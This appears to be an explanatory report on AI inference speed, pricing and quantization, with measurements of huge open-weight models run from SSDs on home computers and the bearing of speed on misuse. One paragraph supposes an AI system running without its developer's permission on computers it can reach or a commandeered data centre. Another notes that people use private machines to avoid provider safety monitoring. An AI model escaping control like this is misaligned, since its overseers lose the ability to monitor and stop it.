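# Which AI threats need fast inference and which work on slow hardware

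## How speed, volume and deadlines decide what a model can be used for

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, as distinct from training it. Jobs differ in how much computing they need and how quickly they need the results. Summarising a letter takes very little computing, and it hardly matters whether the summary arrives in two seconds or two minutes. A telephone conversation also takes little computing in total, but every reply has to come almost at once. Sorting all the mail of a large company takes a great deal of computing at any speed. The ways AI could cause serious harm differ similarly. Some would need a data centre at the moment of use, while others would need only a strong model on a slow private computer and a user willing to wait.

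Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 75,000-word novel is about 100,000 tokens. Most people use hosted models, which run on a provider's computers and answer over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and run the model on a private machine. Private machines run the largest open-weight models at roughly 0.3 to 6 tokens per second, and "slow hardware" here means such a machine.

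### Reading input and writing output

A model reads all the input tokens in parallel and keeps the intermediate results in a cache. It writes the output one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it, and the machine has to load parameters from memory into the processor again for every token. Computing speed therefore limits how fast a model reads, while memory speed usually limits how fast it writes.

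*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calculates how long it takes to read the parameters of Kimi K2.6 from memory on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, which fill 500 gigabytes at four bits each. The rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes per second, so one complete pass through the parameters takes just under a thousandth of a second. The main memory of an ordinary desktop computer is several thousand times slower. Private use is possible only because Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses just a few of its many parts, called experts, for each token. The computer still has to fetch about 32 billion parameters, or some 16 gigabytes, for every token.

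A data centre also serves many users with each pass. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, writing 1,000 tokens for each of 100 users takes about 0.92 seconds, and doing the same for 870 users takes about 1.3 seconds. Above about 870 users, the processors are fully used, so each additional user slows the others without increasing total output. Real racks are slower than the idealised calculation suggests. After fitting it to 111 measured runs, Epoch AI estimated about 400,000 tokens per second for the whole rack. Someone who runs one query at a time on a private machine gets only one user's output from each pass.

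Long inputs reduce these gains, because generating each new token requires computation over all the tokens before it. Epoch AI estimates that the newest Nvidia chips in place at the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens per second if every request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if every request had 128,000. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page for one of its largest models, accordingly lists double the input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens.

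### Latency, throughput and price

The word "fast" can refer to latency, throughput or price per token, and improving one doesn't necessarily improve the others. Latency is the time between a request and its answer. Throughput is the number of tokens a machine produces per second across all the requests it is serving. The price per token can be low even on a service that takes hours to answer.

A rack that generates 400,000 tokens per second in total may give each user only 35. Epoch AI considers that roughly the slowest speed that feels acceptable, and its spot checks in spring 2026 found leading hosted models generating 30 to 60 tokens per second. Adding machines raises throughput but does much less to reduce latency. Ten slow computers working separately can translate ten letters in the time one of them takes to translate one, but the first letter is finished no sooner. A chain of reasoning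 can't be split among them if each step depends on the one before.

Providers charge more for faster output. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its price list from late November 2026, gives a standard rate of $40 per million output tokens for its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and $20 for queued batch work. The fast service costs $80. The fastest costs $120 until the end of February 2027 and $240 after that, twelve times the batch price for the same model. Open-weight models are priced the same way. *GLM-5.2*, a page from the hosting company Doubleword, offers a large Chinese open-weight model at $3.00 per million output tokens in real time, $2.25 with some delay and $1.50 in batch. Delayed work is worth a discount to providers because it lets them spread the load evenly across their hardware, and a user who can wait long enough can do without data-center hardware.

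### Why reasoning models make slow machines slower

Users see only part of what a reasoning model writes, because it works through a problem in hidden text before it answers. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says this text can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which OpenAI bills as output. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, write 10 to 20 times as much.

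This is a short pause on a fast service, but slow hardware can make an exchange of messages more like correspondence by post. The times below include only writing. The last row is the speed that *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists for hosted GLM-5.2.

| Writing speed | 300 tokens (a short reply) | 2,000 tokens (brief reasoning) | 20,000 tokens (long reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
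| 0.3 tokens per second | 17 minutes | 1.9 hours | 18.5 hours |
| 1 token per second | 5 minutes | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 6 tokens per second | 50 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 35 tokens per second | 9 seconds | 57 seconds | 9.5 minutes |
| 103 tokens per second | 3 seconds | 19 seconds | 3.2 minutes |

However, newer models can solve the same problems with less reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. At one token per second, that reduction would shorten the work from sixteen months to two. Nobody can run either model at home, so the example shows only how far the token count can fall. A similar reduction in open-weight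 models would let an old computer finish the same work sooner without new hardware.

### Four questions and the required rate

Whether slow hardware is good enough for a task comes down to four questions, and they apply to a harmful use in the same way as to a harmless one:

1. What is the longest tolerable wait for each reply?
2. How many tokens does the whole task need?
3. What is the deadline?
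4. How capable must the model be?

The number of tokens and the deadline combine into the required rate:

required rate = tokens to generate ÷ seconds available

Suppose a reader wants a 100,000-token translation of a book within a week. A week has 604,800 seconds, so the model must write 0.17 tokens per second. Even the slowest machines in the slow range, at 0.3 tokens per second, would finish in under four days. If the model also writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token of translation, the total rises to 1.1 million tokens and the required rate to 1.8 tokens per second. The slowest machines can't reach that rate, but the faster ones in the slow range can. The wait for any single page hardly matters, since the reader wants the book at the end of the week.

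Interpreting a live conversation, by contrast, needs only a modest average rate but low latency. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 200 tokens a minute, or 3.3 per second, which the better slow machines can sustain. They would still be too slow, because a twenty-word sentence is about 27 tokens, and at 3.3 tokens per second the listener gets the end of it eight seconds after the writing starts. To finish the sentence within two seconds, a machine has to write more than 13 tokens per second, even if it does no reasoning. Both the average rate and the latency therefore need checking.

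Volume can also be the obstacle. A help desk that answers 10,000 emails a day at 300 tokens each must write 35 tokens per second. Its customers may be willing to wait an hour for a reply, but one machine writing 6 tokens per second can answer only about 1,700 emails a day. Adding machines does help in this case. Six of them would be enough, as would thirty-five machines that each write one token per second.

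The required rate is a minimum because it doesn't account for the time a model spends reading. This matters most for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools and rereading the record of what they have done. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) puts rereading stored conversation at 96 to 99% of what coding agents spend on tokens. A machine that keeps its cache avoids most of this work, but it still has to read any new text, and a slow processor takes a long time to read a long document.

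The other three answers matter only if the model is capable enough. People with private machines are less far behind in capability than one might expect. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. That gap is for the full open-weight models, and fitting one onto a small machine may reduce its quality further.

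A weaker model can sometimes match a better model's answer by generating more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that scores on a set of graduate-level science questions rose only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held fixed. The rest of the progress coincided with higher spending on inference. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and software engineering. Where generating more tokens does help, it adds days of waiting for a user on slow hardware.

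### What hosted inference costs

Hosted inference became much cheaper in 2026. In June, OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the end of September, its successor GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 and $10, according to Woolf's timeline of announcements. The price of the small model Luna fell from $1 and $6 to $0.10 and $0.50 over the same period. At the top of the range, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for the company's most capable generally available model, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. OpenAI also charges $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Hosted GLM-5.2 costs between $1.50 and $4.40 per million output tokens, depending on the host and the urgency.

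Average prices across the whole market have also fallen. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) cites an index of token prices that dropped below $1 per million tokens in October, 54% below its late-May peak. Part of the drop comes from customers switching to cheaper models and from agents re-reading cached text at a discount, so the index overstates how much the price of any one model has fallen.

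Estimates of the longer trend disagree, mostly because they hold different things constant. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, an early estimate, found that the price of reaching a given test score fell 9- to 900-fold a year, but it ignored the growing number of tokens that reasoning models write. Gundlach and colleagues counted those tokens, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and found that the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. Over the same period, the cost of running the best model rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted a broader set of posted prices for quality and found that they fell by only about 40% a year up to July 2026, with no clear fall in the price per completed task. Its data end just before most of the cuts in Woolf's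 timeline.

For slow hardware, the more useful figure from Gundlach and colleagues is the gain of about three times a year that remained after they removed the effects of competition and better chips. They attribute this gain to better algorithms and training. An unchanged home computer doesn't benefit from price competition between providers, but it can run next year's open-weight model. It would not get the full threefold gain, because some of the improvement comes from techniques that help only when a machine serves many users at once.

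The low prices may not last. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose in 2026 while token prices fell, which puts financial pressure on providers. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to serve them 3.4-fold. It expected the best models to become more expensive, but the list prices of those models have fallen so far.

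### Who would be left with slow hardware

At present almost nobody would choose slow hardware to save money. Translating the 100,000-token book means reading about 100,000 tokens and writing about as many. That costs $1.20 on GPT-6.2 Sol and about 20 cents with GLM-5.2 on Doubleword's batch service. A home computer writing one token per second would need 28 hours. If it draws 200 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity comes to about 83 cents, not including the computer.

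Some people would accept the cost and delay of running a model on their own machine to avoid monitoring. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and when its biology and cybersecurity safeguards flag a query, it often passes the query to a less capable model. Someone planning a crime and a law firm with confidential papers both have reason to avoid such a service, so using a private machine is weak evidence of bad intent.

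Others have no access to the capabilities they want. OpenAI offers its specialised cybersecurity and life-science models only through its Trusted Access programme, and Anthropic asks security teams and biologists to apply for verification before it adjusts its safeguards. Everyone can also lose access at once, as happened for a time in 2026 with Claude Fable 5. But people whom OpenAI and Anthropic turn away can still avoid slow hardware. Companies such as Doubleword host open-weight models at ordinary speeds, and anyone with the money can rent or buy better chips. The only people left with a few tokens per second are those who cannot afford fast machines of their own and who either distrust every host or are refused by every host. They are a much smaller group than all users of open-weight models.

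An AI system running without its developer's permission might also be limited to slow hardware. It would have no account in its own name and no lawful income, so it might have to use whatever computers it could reach. It is hard to say how slow those would be. A copy on a home computer would be as slow as a model that a person runs there, while a copy that had gained the use of a data centre would have plenty of speed until somebody noticed it.

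## Running a 744-billion-parameter model from a home computer's disk

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. Its original files take up 756 GB. Compressed to four bits per parameter, the model loses some accuracy and still takes up about 370 GB. Few home computers have that much memory, but many have that much free space on a solid-state drive (SSD). Colibri, a free program by Vincenzo Fornaro, keeps most of the model on the drive and reads in the parts needed for each token, a technique called offloading. Fornaro wrote Colibri on a 12-core laptop with 25 GB of memory and announced it on the forum Hacker News as vforno, in *Getting GLM 5.2 running on my slow computer*. The model generated about 0.1 tokens per second on that laptop.

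Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* reports a test of GLM-5.2 on a better machine, a workstation with an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 processor, 128 GB of memory and an SSD that delivered 2.99 gigabytes per second. The model generated 0.28 to 0.42 tokens per second, depending on the settings. The fastest settings gave one token every 2.4 seconds, or about 36,000 a day.

### What stays in memory and what comes from the disk

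A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 78 of them in GLM-5.2. Each layer starts with attention, a calculation that relates the token to the text before it. In an ordinary model, the token then goes through one large block of parameters. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, 75 of GLM-5.2's layers instead have 256 smaller blocks, the routed experts, and one shared expert that every token uses. A small component, the router, scores the 256 experts for the token at hand, and the layer runs only the eight with the highest scores. Lv, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment*, give the general formula for combining their results:

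result = g₁E₁(h) + g₂E₂(h) + … + g₈E₈(h)

Here h is the output of the attention step, E₁(h) is what the first selected expert computes from it, and g₁ is that expert's share of the total score.

The parts that every token uses, mainly attention and the shared experts, take 9.9 GB at four bits and stay in memory. Each routed expert takes about 19 MB. A token needs eight of them in each of 75 layers, so it uses 600 experts, or about 11.4 GB. Fornaro's *colibrì* rounds this to 11 GB. The next token may need any of the others, so the whole 370 GB has to stay available.

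The workstation still had plenty of free memory, which Colibri used to cache recently used experts. When the cache was full, Colibri dropped the experts that had gone unused for longest. The cache had room for 56 of the 256 experts in each layer, or 22%. If every expert were equally likely to be needed, 22% of requests would have been for an expert already in the cache. The actual share was 60 to 69%, because neighbouring tokens tend to use the same experts.

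*Cacheable by Design?* (Suram, 2026) measured this tendency in a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. When one token used an expert, the next token used it 44% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. In a simulation, a cache holding 13.4% of the experts met 66% of requests. Code used a very different set of experts from prose, mathematics or medical text, so the cache has to refill when the subject changes.

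### How the disk and the processor limit speed

If each token needs D gigabytes from the disk, and the disk delivers at most B gigabytes per second, reading alone takes D ÷ B seconds. Therefore:

tokens per second ≤ B ÷ D

Without a cache, the workstation's limit would be 2.99 ÷ 11.4, or 0.26 tokens per second. The measured speeds are all higher only because the cache supplies some of the data, and D counts just the rest. With normal routing, Colibri requested about 576 experts per token and found 68% of them in memory. It read the remaining 3.5 GB or so from the disk, which raises the limit to 0.84 tokens per second. The measured speed was about 0.3. Another setting skips experts with low scores, which the project says reduces quality slightly. It cut the requests to about 331 and the disk reads to about 2 GB per token, for a limit of 1.5 tokens per second. The measured speed was 0.42.

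In both cases the machine reached only about a third of the speed the disk would allow. Sleeping Robots' timings for the faster setting explain much of the difference. Writing 24 tokens took 56.7 seconds, of which the processor spent 22.7 waiting for the disk and 26.8 multiplying the experts' parameters. Attention and other work took the rest. Even with no wait for the disk, the processor would have needed 1.4 seconds per token, or about 0.7 tokens per second. This version of Colibri ran only on the main processor and did not use the machine's graphics chip.

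A computer can do some calculation while it reads, but the order of the steps limits how much. The router has to finish before the program knows which experts to fetch, and the next layer can't start until those experts have done their work. Li (2026), in *DeepInfer-Mac*, approximates the result as:

time per token ≈ calculation time + (data from disk ÷ disk speed) − overlap

The overlap is the time spent reading from disk while the processor does other work. Li increased it by predicting which experts the next layer would need and fetching them early. This required reading 5% more data but raised the speed of a DeepSeek model of about 750 billion parameters from 0.92 to 1.11 tokens per second on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. Those were short tests with a warm cache. Complete requests that began with an empty cache ran at 0.21 to 0.72 tokens per second.

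Whether the disk or the processor limits speed depends largely on how much of the model fits in memory. Stevens (2026), in *A 150B MoE on a Developer Laptop*, used Colibri to run an 85 GB model on a laptop with 61 GB of memory. The model generated 1.11 tokens per second, and the drive spent less than eleven seconds of a three-minute run delivering data. An infinitely fast drive would have raised the speed only to about 1.18 tokens per second.

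Suram's desktop depended far more on its disk. It had 32 GB of memory for Qwen3-235B, a 134 GB model that needed about 12 GB of data per token. The SSD read 2.4 GB per second, so the formula gives a limit of 0.20 tokens per second. The machine managed 0.128 from a cold start and 0.44 once warm. The warm speed would take 5.3 GB per second, so memory must have supplied more than half of the data, although Suram describes that speed as an exact match for the disk's limit.

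### Why speculative decoding slowed the workstation

Speculative decoding is a common way to make models generate text faster. A small component drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, so each pass can yield several tokens when the drafts are right. This works well for an ordinary model, which loads the same parameters whether it checks one token or four.

GLM-5.2 includes a component that drafts tokens. On Sleeping Robots' workstation, 52% of its drafts were correct, and each pass yielded 2.67 tokens on average. But turning the component on lowered the best speed from 0.42 to 0.29 tokens per second, because each drafted token needs its own set of experts, and the computer has to fetch them even when the draft is wrong. The number of experts requested per token rose from about 331 to about 914, while the share the cache supplied fell from 69% to 60%. By these figures,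 the disk had to deliver around 7 GB per token instead of 2.

Keeping more experts in memory doesn't always solve the problem. JustVugg reports a case in which drafting reduced speed by 32% even though the cache met about 85% of requests. With a different model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, drafting increased speed by 16 to 20%.

### Results on other machines

Some large models run much faster than GLM-5.2 on similar hardware. *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* (Willison, March 2026) reports that Dan Woods ran Qwen3.5-397B at 5.5 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip and 48 GB of memory. He compressed the experts to two bits per parameter and used four per layer instead of the usual ten. The two-bit version was bad at calling tools, so Woods switched to four bits, and the speed fell to 4.36 tokens per second.

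The four-bit version reads much less per token than GLM-5.2 does. *Zero Python, Zero Frameworks, 397 Billion Parameters* (2026) gives the size of each expert as about 6.75 MB, so reading four experts in each of 60 layers takes 1.6 GB per token. Reading all ten experts per layer would take about 4 GB. *PagedMoE* (2026) tested the same model with ten experts and found that waiting for the SSD still took up a substantial part of each token's time at practical cache sizes.

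Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, and Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5* puts its size at 600 GB. A later post by Willison (2026) reported that Daniel Isaac ran it at about 1.7 tokens per second on an M4 Max with 128 GB of memory. The post also mentioned Qwen3.5-397B running on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second.

Another hobbyist ran Kimi K2.5 from memory instead of an SSD. Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks* describes the workstation, which had a Xeon processor, a graphics card with 12 GB of memory and 768 GB of second-hand Optane, a discontinued type of memory. Optane is two or three times slower than ordinary memory but responds much faster than an SSD. The whole model fitted in the Optane, and the machine generated about 4 tokens per second.

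GLM-5.2 has also become faster on home hardware. JustVugg lists 1.83 tokens per second, or one token every 0.55 seconds, with a warm cache on a 128 GB machine with the same processor as Sleeping Robots' workstation. Sleeping Robots' processor needed 1.1 seconds just to multiply the experts, so the calculation must have become faster too. In another test, storing a copy of the model on a second SSD and reading from both raised the speed by 37.5%.

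The table also includes two machines too fast to count as slow hardware. One has six RTX 5090 graphics cards and keeps all of GLM-5.2's experts in memory, so it doesn't wait for the disk while generating text. The other, described in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), has two server processors, 1.15 TB of memory and two RTX 5090s, and runs DeepSeek-R1 at its original precision.

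| Model | Machine | Tokens per second | Tokens per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (744 billion parameters) | Laptop, 25 GB | 0.05–0.1 | 4,300–8,600 | JustVugg |
| GLM-5.2 | Ryzen AI Max+ 395, 128 GB | 0.28–0.42 | 24,000–36,000 | Sleeping Robots |
| GLM-5.2 | Ryzen AI Max+ 395, 128 GB, warm cache | 1.83 | 158,000 | JustVugg |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (about 750 billion) | MacBook Air M4, 24 GB | 0.21–0.72 | 18,000–62,000 | Li |
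| Qwen3.5-397B, two-bit, four experts | MacBook Pro M3 Max, 48 GB | 5.5 | 475,000 | Willison |
| Qwen3.5-397B, four-bit, four experts | MacBook Pro M3 Max, 48 GB | 4.36 | 377,000 | Willison |
| Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | M4 Max, 128 GB | 1.7 | 147,000 | Willison |
| Kimi K2.5 | Xeon workstation, 768 GB Optane | 4 | 346,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | SSD reading at 6.3 GB per second | 0.11 | 9,200 | JustVugg |
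| GLM-5.2 | Six RTX 5090s | 9.0–9.2 | 778,000–795,000 | JustVugg |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | Two server processors, 1.15 TB, two RTX 5090s | 21.5 | 1.86 million | Wang and colleagues |

Most of these figures come from enthusiasts who were trying to get the best speed from their own machines, and some of the runs were very short. Sleeping Robots generated 24 tokens at a time, and Li's three ordinary requests produced between 25 and 69. The daily totals are therefore only estimates, since a full day's work could go faster as the cache fills with useful experts, or slower as the text gets longer and the computer heats up.

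Those 36,000 tokens a day also include reasoning that the user may never read, so a model that reasons for 20,000 tokens before each answer finishes fewer than two answers a day. Smaller models are much faster because they fit in memory. Sleeping Robots' workstation normally runs a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model at 33.5 tokens per second, 80 times as fast as its best result with GLM-5.2.

### Long inputs and agents

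Reading a long prompt from scratch is slow on these machines. Writing one token uses only a few experts from each layer, but a prompt of several thousand tokens can use most of them. For GLM-5.2, the computer may have to read almost the whole 370 GB file, which would take about two minutes from Sleeping Robots' SSD. It can apply each expert to all the tokens that need it before moving to the next, so the time per token falls as the prompt gets longer. On Li's MacBook Air, the first word of the answer appeared after 65 seconds for a 22-token prompt and after 309 seconds for a 3,764-token prompt, or about 12 tokens per second for the longer one. Suram's desktop, using other software, processed only 0.25 prompt tokens per second.

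This affects agents most. The hosting company Fireworks AI describes a typical agent workload as a 90,000-token prompt with 600 turns and 500 output tokens. Reading the prompt would take about two hours at 12 tokens per second, and more than four days at Suram's speed. If the agent also wrote 500 tokens in each of the 600 turns, writing them would take another eight days at 0.42 tokens per second.

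Colibri saves the intermediate results GLM-5.2 produces as it reads a conversation, so a user can reopen the conversation without waiting for the model to read it again. JustVugg reports that, in a test with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and an agent's conversation of 14,810 tokens, keeping such results in place cut the second turn from 86 seconds to 4.9. An agent still has to wait while the model reads each new file or error message.

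A good graphics card speeds up reading the prompt more than writing the answer. In a result JustVugg lists, an RTX 5080 running a smaller DeepSeek model read a 3,324-token prompt in 90 seconds, or 37 tokens per second, but wrote only 1.5 to 1.6 tokens per second. The machine built by Wang and colleagues can read 32,000 tokens within 30 seconds.

### Running many requests at once

Batching compensates for slow storage by processing several requests together, so that they share the work of loading parameters. Li describes how FlexGen, a 2023 system, spread a model across graphics memory, main memory and disk to serve large batches.

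If 250 unrelated requests shared each full pass through GLM-5.2's 370 GB of experts, a pass would take about 124 seconds at 2.99 GB per second and produce one token for every request. The total would be two tokens per second, nearly five times the workstation's best measured speed. But each request would get only one token every two minutes, so a 500-token answer would take 17 hours. The real gain would be smaller because this estimate leaves out calculation, which already took longer than waiting for the disk when the workstation served a single request.

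Suram tried batching with Qwen3-235B and found a much lower limit. Running eight requests together raised the total speed from 0.128 to 0.189 tokens per second, so each request got one token every 42 seconds. With 32 requests, the total fell to 0.087 because the operating system could not manage so many competing reads. Suram suggests that software designed to read the file from start to finish could avoid this, but did not build it.

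Keeping the whole model in memory avoids reading from disk, but larger batches still require loading more experts. When Lv and colleagues raised the batch size from 8 to 24 on a small Qwen model, the number of experts in use roughly doubled, from 13 to 27. On the machine built by Wang and colleagues, running two requests at once raised total output by 56% over a single request, but each ran at 16.8 tokens per second instead of 21.5. Six requests raised the total by only 61% over a single request, leaving each with fewer than six tokens per second. Batching on private hardware therefore suits many separate jobs that don't need quick results.

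### Electricity and privacy

A machine's power consumption and speed determine how much electricity it uses per token:

kilowatt-hours per million tokens = watts ÷ (3.6 × tokens per second)

Sleeping Robots did not report the workstation's power consumption. At 0.42 tokens per second, generating a million tokens would take almost four weeks. If the workstation drew 100 watts, it would use about 66 kilowatt-hours in that time, which would cost $9.90 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Hosted GLM-5.2 costs $1.50 to $4.40 per million output tokens, so the electricity alone would cost at least twice as much. The hosted model is also hundreds of times faster. Baseten's *How we built the world's fastest API for GLM-5.2* advertises more than 280 tokens per second, enough to generate a million tokens in an hour.

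The gap narrows at higher speeds. At 1.83 tokens per second and the same 100 watts, a million tokens would use 15 kilowatt-hours, or about $2.30 of electricity. That is within the range of hosted prices, although hosting providers would also charge for input. A faster machine uses just as much electricity per token if its power consumption rises in proportion to its speed. If the six RTX 5090s and the computer around them drew 2,000 watts, they would use about 61 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, almost as much as the workstation at 0.42 tokens per second.

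Slow inference at home is therefore hard to justify on price, but it keeps prompts and answers away from any provider. When vforno announced Colibri on Hacker News, one user pointed out that some hosts offered GLM-5.2 for free, and another replied that people who compare home and hosted models often ignore privacy. A third had found models as slow as one token per second useful for overnight projects, but thought 0.05 to 0.1 was too slow for almost anything. A machine that runs all night at 100 watts uses about as much power as a large television, so nobody could identify it from a household electricity bill.

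## What compressed and smaller models lose

The home-computer speeds for GLM-5.2 are for a copy compressed to four bits per parameter. A user who wants more speed can compress the model further, so that the machine reads less data for each token, or choose a smaller model that fits in memory. Either way the answers get worse, and how much worse depends heavily on the task.

### How quantization works

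Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. Developers usually publish parameters at 16 or 8 bits each. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so four-bit quantization stores a small whole number for each parameter and one scale for each block of parameters. The computer multiplies the number by the scale to restore the parameter. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open-weight models, describes a common four-bit format with blocks of 32.

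For example, a block might have four parameters, the largest of which is 0.70. If the whole numbers run from −7 to 7, the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7, or 0.10.

| Step | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Divide by the scale | 7.0 | −3.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Round and store | 7 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Restore | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Error | 0 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

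With two bits, using only the whole numbers −1, 0 and 1, the scale would be 0.70. The first parameter would keep its value, but the other three would become zero. More careful methods reduce the damage by adjusting some parameters to compensate for errors in others, or by keeping more bits where errors matter most.

The size of the file follows from the number of bits:

size in bytes = parameters × bits ÷ 8

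For 744 billion parameters, this gives 1,488 GB at 16 bits, 372 GB at 4 bits and 186 GB at 2 bits. Real files are larger because they also store the scales and keep the most important layers at 8 or 16 bits. The previous GLM model also has 744 billion parameters, and Unsloth's guide to it, *GLM-5.1*, lists 220 GB for the "2-bit" version and 200 GB for the "1-bit" version. The "1-bit" file therefore averages more than 2 bits per parameter.

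### Scores at four, three and two bits

Compressing a large model to four bits per weight usually reduces its performance only slightly. Unsloth tested DeepSeek-V3.1, which is nearly as large as GLM-5.2, on Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. With reasoning turned off, the original model solved 71.6% of them and the four-bit version solved 69.7%.

Smaller models have less room for error. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compressed three reasoning models of 4 to 30 billion parameters with several methods. Its tests included the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) introduced a new compression method and tested it on Qwen3.8-27B, using the AIME and DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that take an agent about 50 minutes each.

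The table gives scores in percent. The figures from Lian and colleagues are for AWQ, a widely used method.

| Model | Test | Original | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aider Polyglot | 71.6 | 69.7 | 68.4 | 65.8 | Unsloth |
| Qwen3-30B | AIME | 86.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | – | Lian and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 76.7 | 80.0 | 20.0 | – | Lian and colleagues |
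| Qwen3.8-27B | AIME | 97.7 | – | 98.3 | 86.0 | Kim |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSWE | 38.9 | – | 41.6 | 29.2 | Kim |

Some compressed models score higher than their originals, but only by amounts that could be due to chance. Even the file format can change a score by a few points. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), one five-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.1% on grade-school mathematics and another scored 75.7%.

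The quantization method matters more as the model gets smaller. Simple rounding to four bits, as in the worked example, cut Qwen3-4B's AIME score from 76.7% to 50%, while AWQ at four bits caused no measurable drop. The larger Qwen3-30B lost only 3.4 points with either method.

Small models often stop working when compressed from three bits to two. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three models of 7 to 11 billion parameters on 67 tasks that required calling software tools. The best model completed 71.6% of the tasks at three bits and 4.5% at two, where it mostly stopped using the tools and made up answers. The other two also collapsed. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost about six points at two bits. Its larger size probably explains much of the difference, though the tests and methods also differed.

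### Facts, long reasoning and long documents

Models compressed to four bits recall slightly fewer facts. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The eight-bit versions usually recalled facts about as well as the originals, but the four-bit versions did somewhat worse, especially those of the smaller models. Recall fell most for the kinds of fact that the originals already recalled poorly. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru et al., 2025) had models write biographies and found that four-bit compression lowered their accuracy scores by 1.3 to 2.1 points. Most of that drop came from responses that contained no checkable claims.

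Very small models lose much more when compressed. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) reports that compressing a model with half a billion parameters to four bits raised the rate at which it invented software package names from 54% to 99%.

Compression degrades long reasoning more than short answers. In tests by Lian and colleagues, Qwen3-4B compressed to three bits with AWQ lost an average of 26.8 points on reasoning tests but only 3.3 on general ones. Qwen3-30B lost 6.4 points on the reasoning tests and 4.3 on the general ones.

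The compressed models also wrote longer reasoning, with more repetition. At four bits, Qwen3-30B wrote 4 to 14% more reasoning than the original with three of the methods, and 43% more with simple rounding. At three bits, the increase was 19 to 60%. On slow hardware, the point of compressing further is to read less data, and going from four bits to three cuts the data per token by a quarter. But the longer reasoning would reduce the saving per answer to about 13% with AWQ. With a method called HQQ, the machine would have to read about 16% more per answer than at four bits.

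The effect of compression on tasks with long documents varies from model to model. Mekala and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on tasks that included finding details hidden in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Compressing the models to eight bits lowered their average score across all tasks by less than a point, and compressing them to four bits lowered it by 1.8 to 6.9 points, depending on the method. The losses in finding details grew with the length of the text. In one multilingual test, a common four-bit method lowered Llama-3.1 70B's score by 59 points but did not lower Qwen-2.5 72B's. Losses also tended to be larger in languages other than English.

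Newer models and methods appear to avoid much of this loss. Qwen3.8-27B did as well at 2.5 bits as at 16 bits on the DeepSWE tasks, which have a median context of 92,000 tokens.

### How small errors add up in agent work

In agent work, one mistake can spoil all the later steps. If each step fails with probability e, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is:

chance of success = (1 − e)ⁿ

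An agent makes about 150 tool calls in an average DeepSWE task. The last column below assumes the agent notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors.

| Errors per step | 10 steps | 150 steps | 150 steps with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 47% | 93% |
| 1% | 90% | 22% | 86% |
| 2% | 82% | 5% | 74% |

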